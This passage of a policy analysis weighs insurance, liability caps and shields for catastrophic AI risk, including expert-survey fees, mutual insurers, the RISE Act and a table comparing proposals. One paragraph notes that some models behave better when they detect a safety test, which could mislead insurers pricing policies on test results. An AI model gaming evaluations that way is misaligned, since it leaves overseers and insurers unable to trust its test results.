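Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticizes American nuclear law because reactor owners' fees for government indemnity depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to run it more carefully. He proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Each expert would judge the chance of a disaster and predict what the others would answer. The government would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the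 group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as an expert expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would take part too, but the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

This method rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs can still be wrong. In the example, the fee would be $7 million if experts put the yearly chance at 0.01 percent and $700 million if they put it at 1 percent. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. Unless the survey distinguished careful developers from careless ones, such a fee would reward smaller training runs instead of safer ones, much as the nuclear fees rewarded smaller reactors.

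Experience would correct a bad estimate very slowly. If ten developers each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the industry would have a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one. At 0.01 percent, the chance would be 99 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore do little to show which estimate was right.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a standard list of criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses are random, that the largest possible loss is limited, and that the premium is acceptable to both insurer and buyer. A liability cap limits the largest loss but doesn't help anyone estimate how likely a loss is.

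Trout and colleagues propose that insurers price policies partly on how AI systems perform in safety tests. This is more promising than waiting for disasters, but some models behave better when they detect a test, so an insurer could end up discounting a policy because the model detected the test. The results would also become outdated quickly. According to the report, the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase over a one-year policy.

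### Whether insurers would inspect or exclude

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous businesses safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews research suggesting that insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increased frequent minor pollution. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100 million. An insurer that could lose billions on one developer would have good reason to send engineers to inspect it.

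If the law allowed it, an insurer could more simply refuse to offer cover. With an ordinary new risk, insurers sell small policies and learn from the claims. They can't do that when the first claim might bankrupt them, so Trout expects them to leave the market, as many did with terrorism cover after the September 11 attacks. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cover AI, but advise them for now to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from the failure of an upstream model provider. That would exclude the harm from a flaw in one developer's model that affects hundreds of businesses at once.

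Liability insurers can also save money without making anyone safer. If liability depends on fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a developer avoid creating damaging records than to help fix a model. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to argue about. He would require a few large developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, ideally through one mutual, and would bar them from using a captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that brings in no outside money.

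A mutual insurer has some advantages as an inspector. Its members pay for one another's disasters, and it doesn't lose customers to a more lenient competitor. The American nuclear operators' inspection body once forced out the top executives of a utility that hadn't heeded its warnings, by taking those warnings to the company's board and the regulator. AI developers compete more closely than nuclear utilities do, so they might not give a mutual that much power.

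### The arguments over limits

A liability cap need not reduce what victims recover. Victims could never collect more than $10 billion from a developer worth that much, so a $30 billion cap backed by real money would leave them better off. A cap would also give insurers and investors a known maximum to plan around. Trout suggests that raising a cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably make developers less active rather than more careful. Governments tend to help after disasters anyway, so it is better to charge developers for that help in advance than to give it free.

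Lawmakers can also require something the public needs in return for protection from liability. In 1986, Congress shielded vaccine makers from most injury lawsuits and created a compensation program funded by a tax on vaccines. The RISE Act would give developers protection in exchange for information about how their models fail, which they might otherwise keep to themselves.

The claim that developers need protection to keep investing is less convincing. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew more than 300 percent in 2025 without the kind of federal protection that reactor builders wanted. They also cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. This is a reason to insure the firms that use AI, whereas immunity for developers would leave those firms with more of the risk.

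The main objection to a shield like the Illinois one is that developers can substitute paperwork for care. In the testing example, a developer that had published its documents and was not reckless would save nothing in damages by spending the $20 million. The loss would fall first on the victims and then on their health insurers and the taxpayer, none of whom could have run the tests.

### When a cap would be defensible

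The proposals compare as follows on the five questions. The last row assumes that legislators adopt Trout's strict liability together with all three layers.

| Proposal | Liability without proof of fault? | Does the liable party control the risk? | Can it pay? | Must it produce evidence? | Can the developer escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | No | Often not; blame moves downstream | Often not | Summaries, with redactions | Yes, by publishing documents |
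| RISE Act | No | The professional cannot change the model | Up to the professional's insurance | Yes, before any accident | Yes, by disclosing |
| Certification | No | Depends on whom the certificate leaves liable | Not addressed | To the auditor, not necessarily to victims | Yes, with a certificate |
| White House position | No | The criminal controls the act but not the safeguards | Rarely | No | Yes, when someone else breaks the law |
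| Insurance, pool and backstop | Yes | The developer controls the model | Yes, with public money | To the insurer; victims need a separate right | Only above the cap |

The insurance model is the best of these proposals, but, like nuclear law, it would excuse the other firms at fault unless the developer kept a right of recourse against them.

A cap would be defensible if the developer had to pay, without proof of fault, up to a limit well above its own means, and if the insurance and the pool were in place before it released a dangerous model or used one internally. The fee for public protection would have to fall when the developer became safer. A developer that acted recklessly or hid a known danger should lose the cap, but victims should still be able to collect from the pool and the government. Victims would also need access to the logs and the exact version of the model to prove causation.

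Trout would also set an expiry date, so that private companies take over more of the risk as they learn to manage it. That would at least force legislators to reconsider the cap, though Congress has kept extending the nuclear scheme, which it originally set to last ten years.
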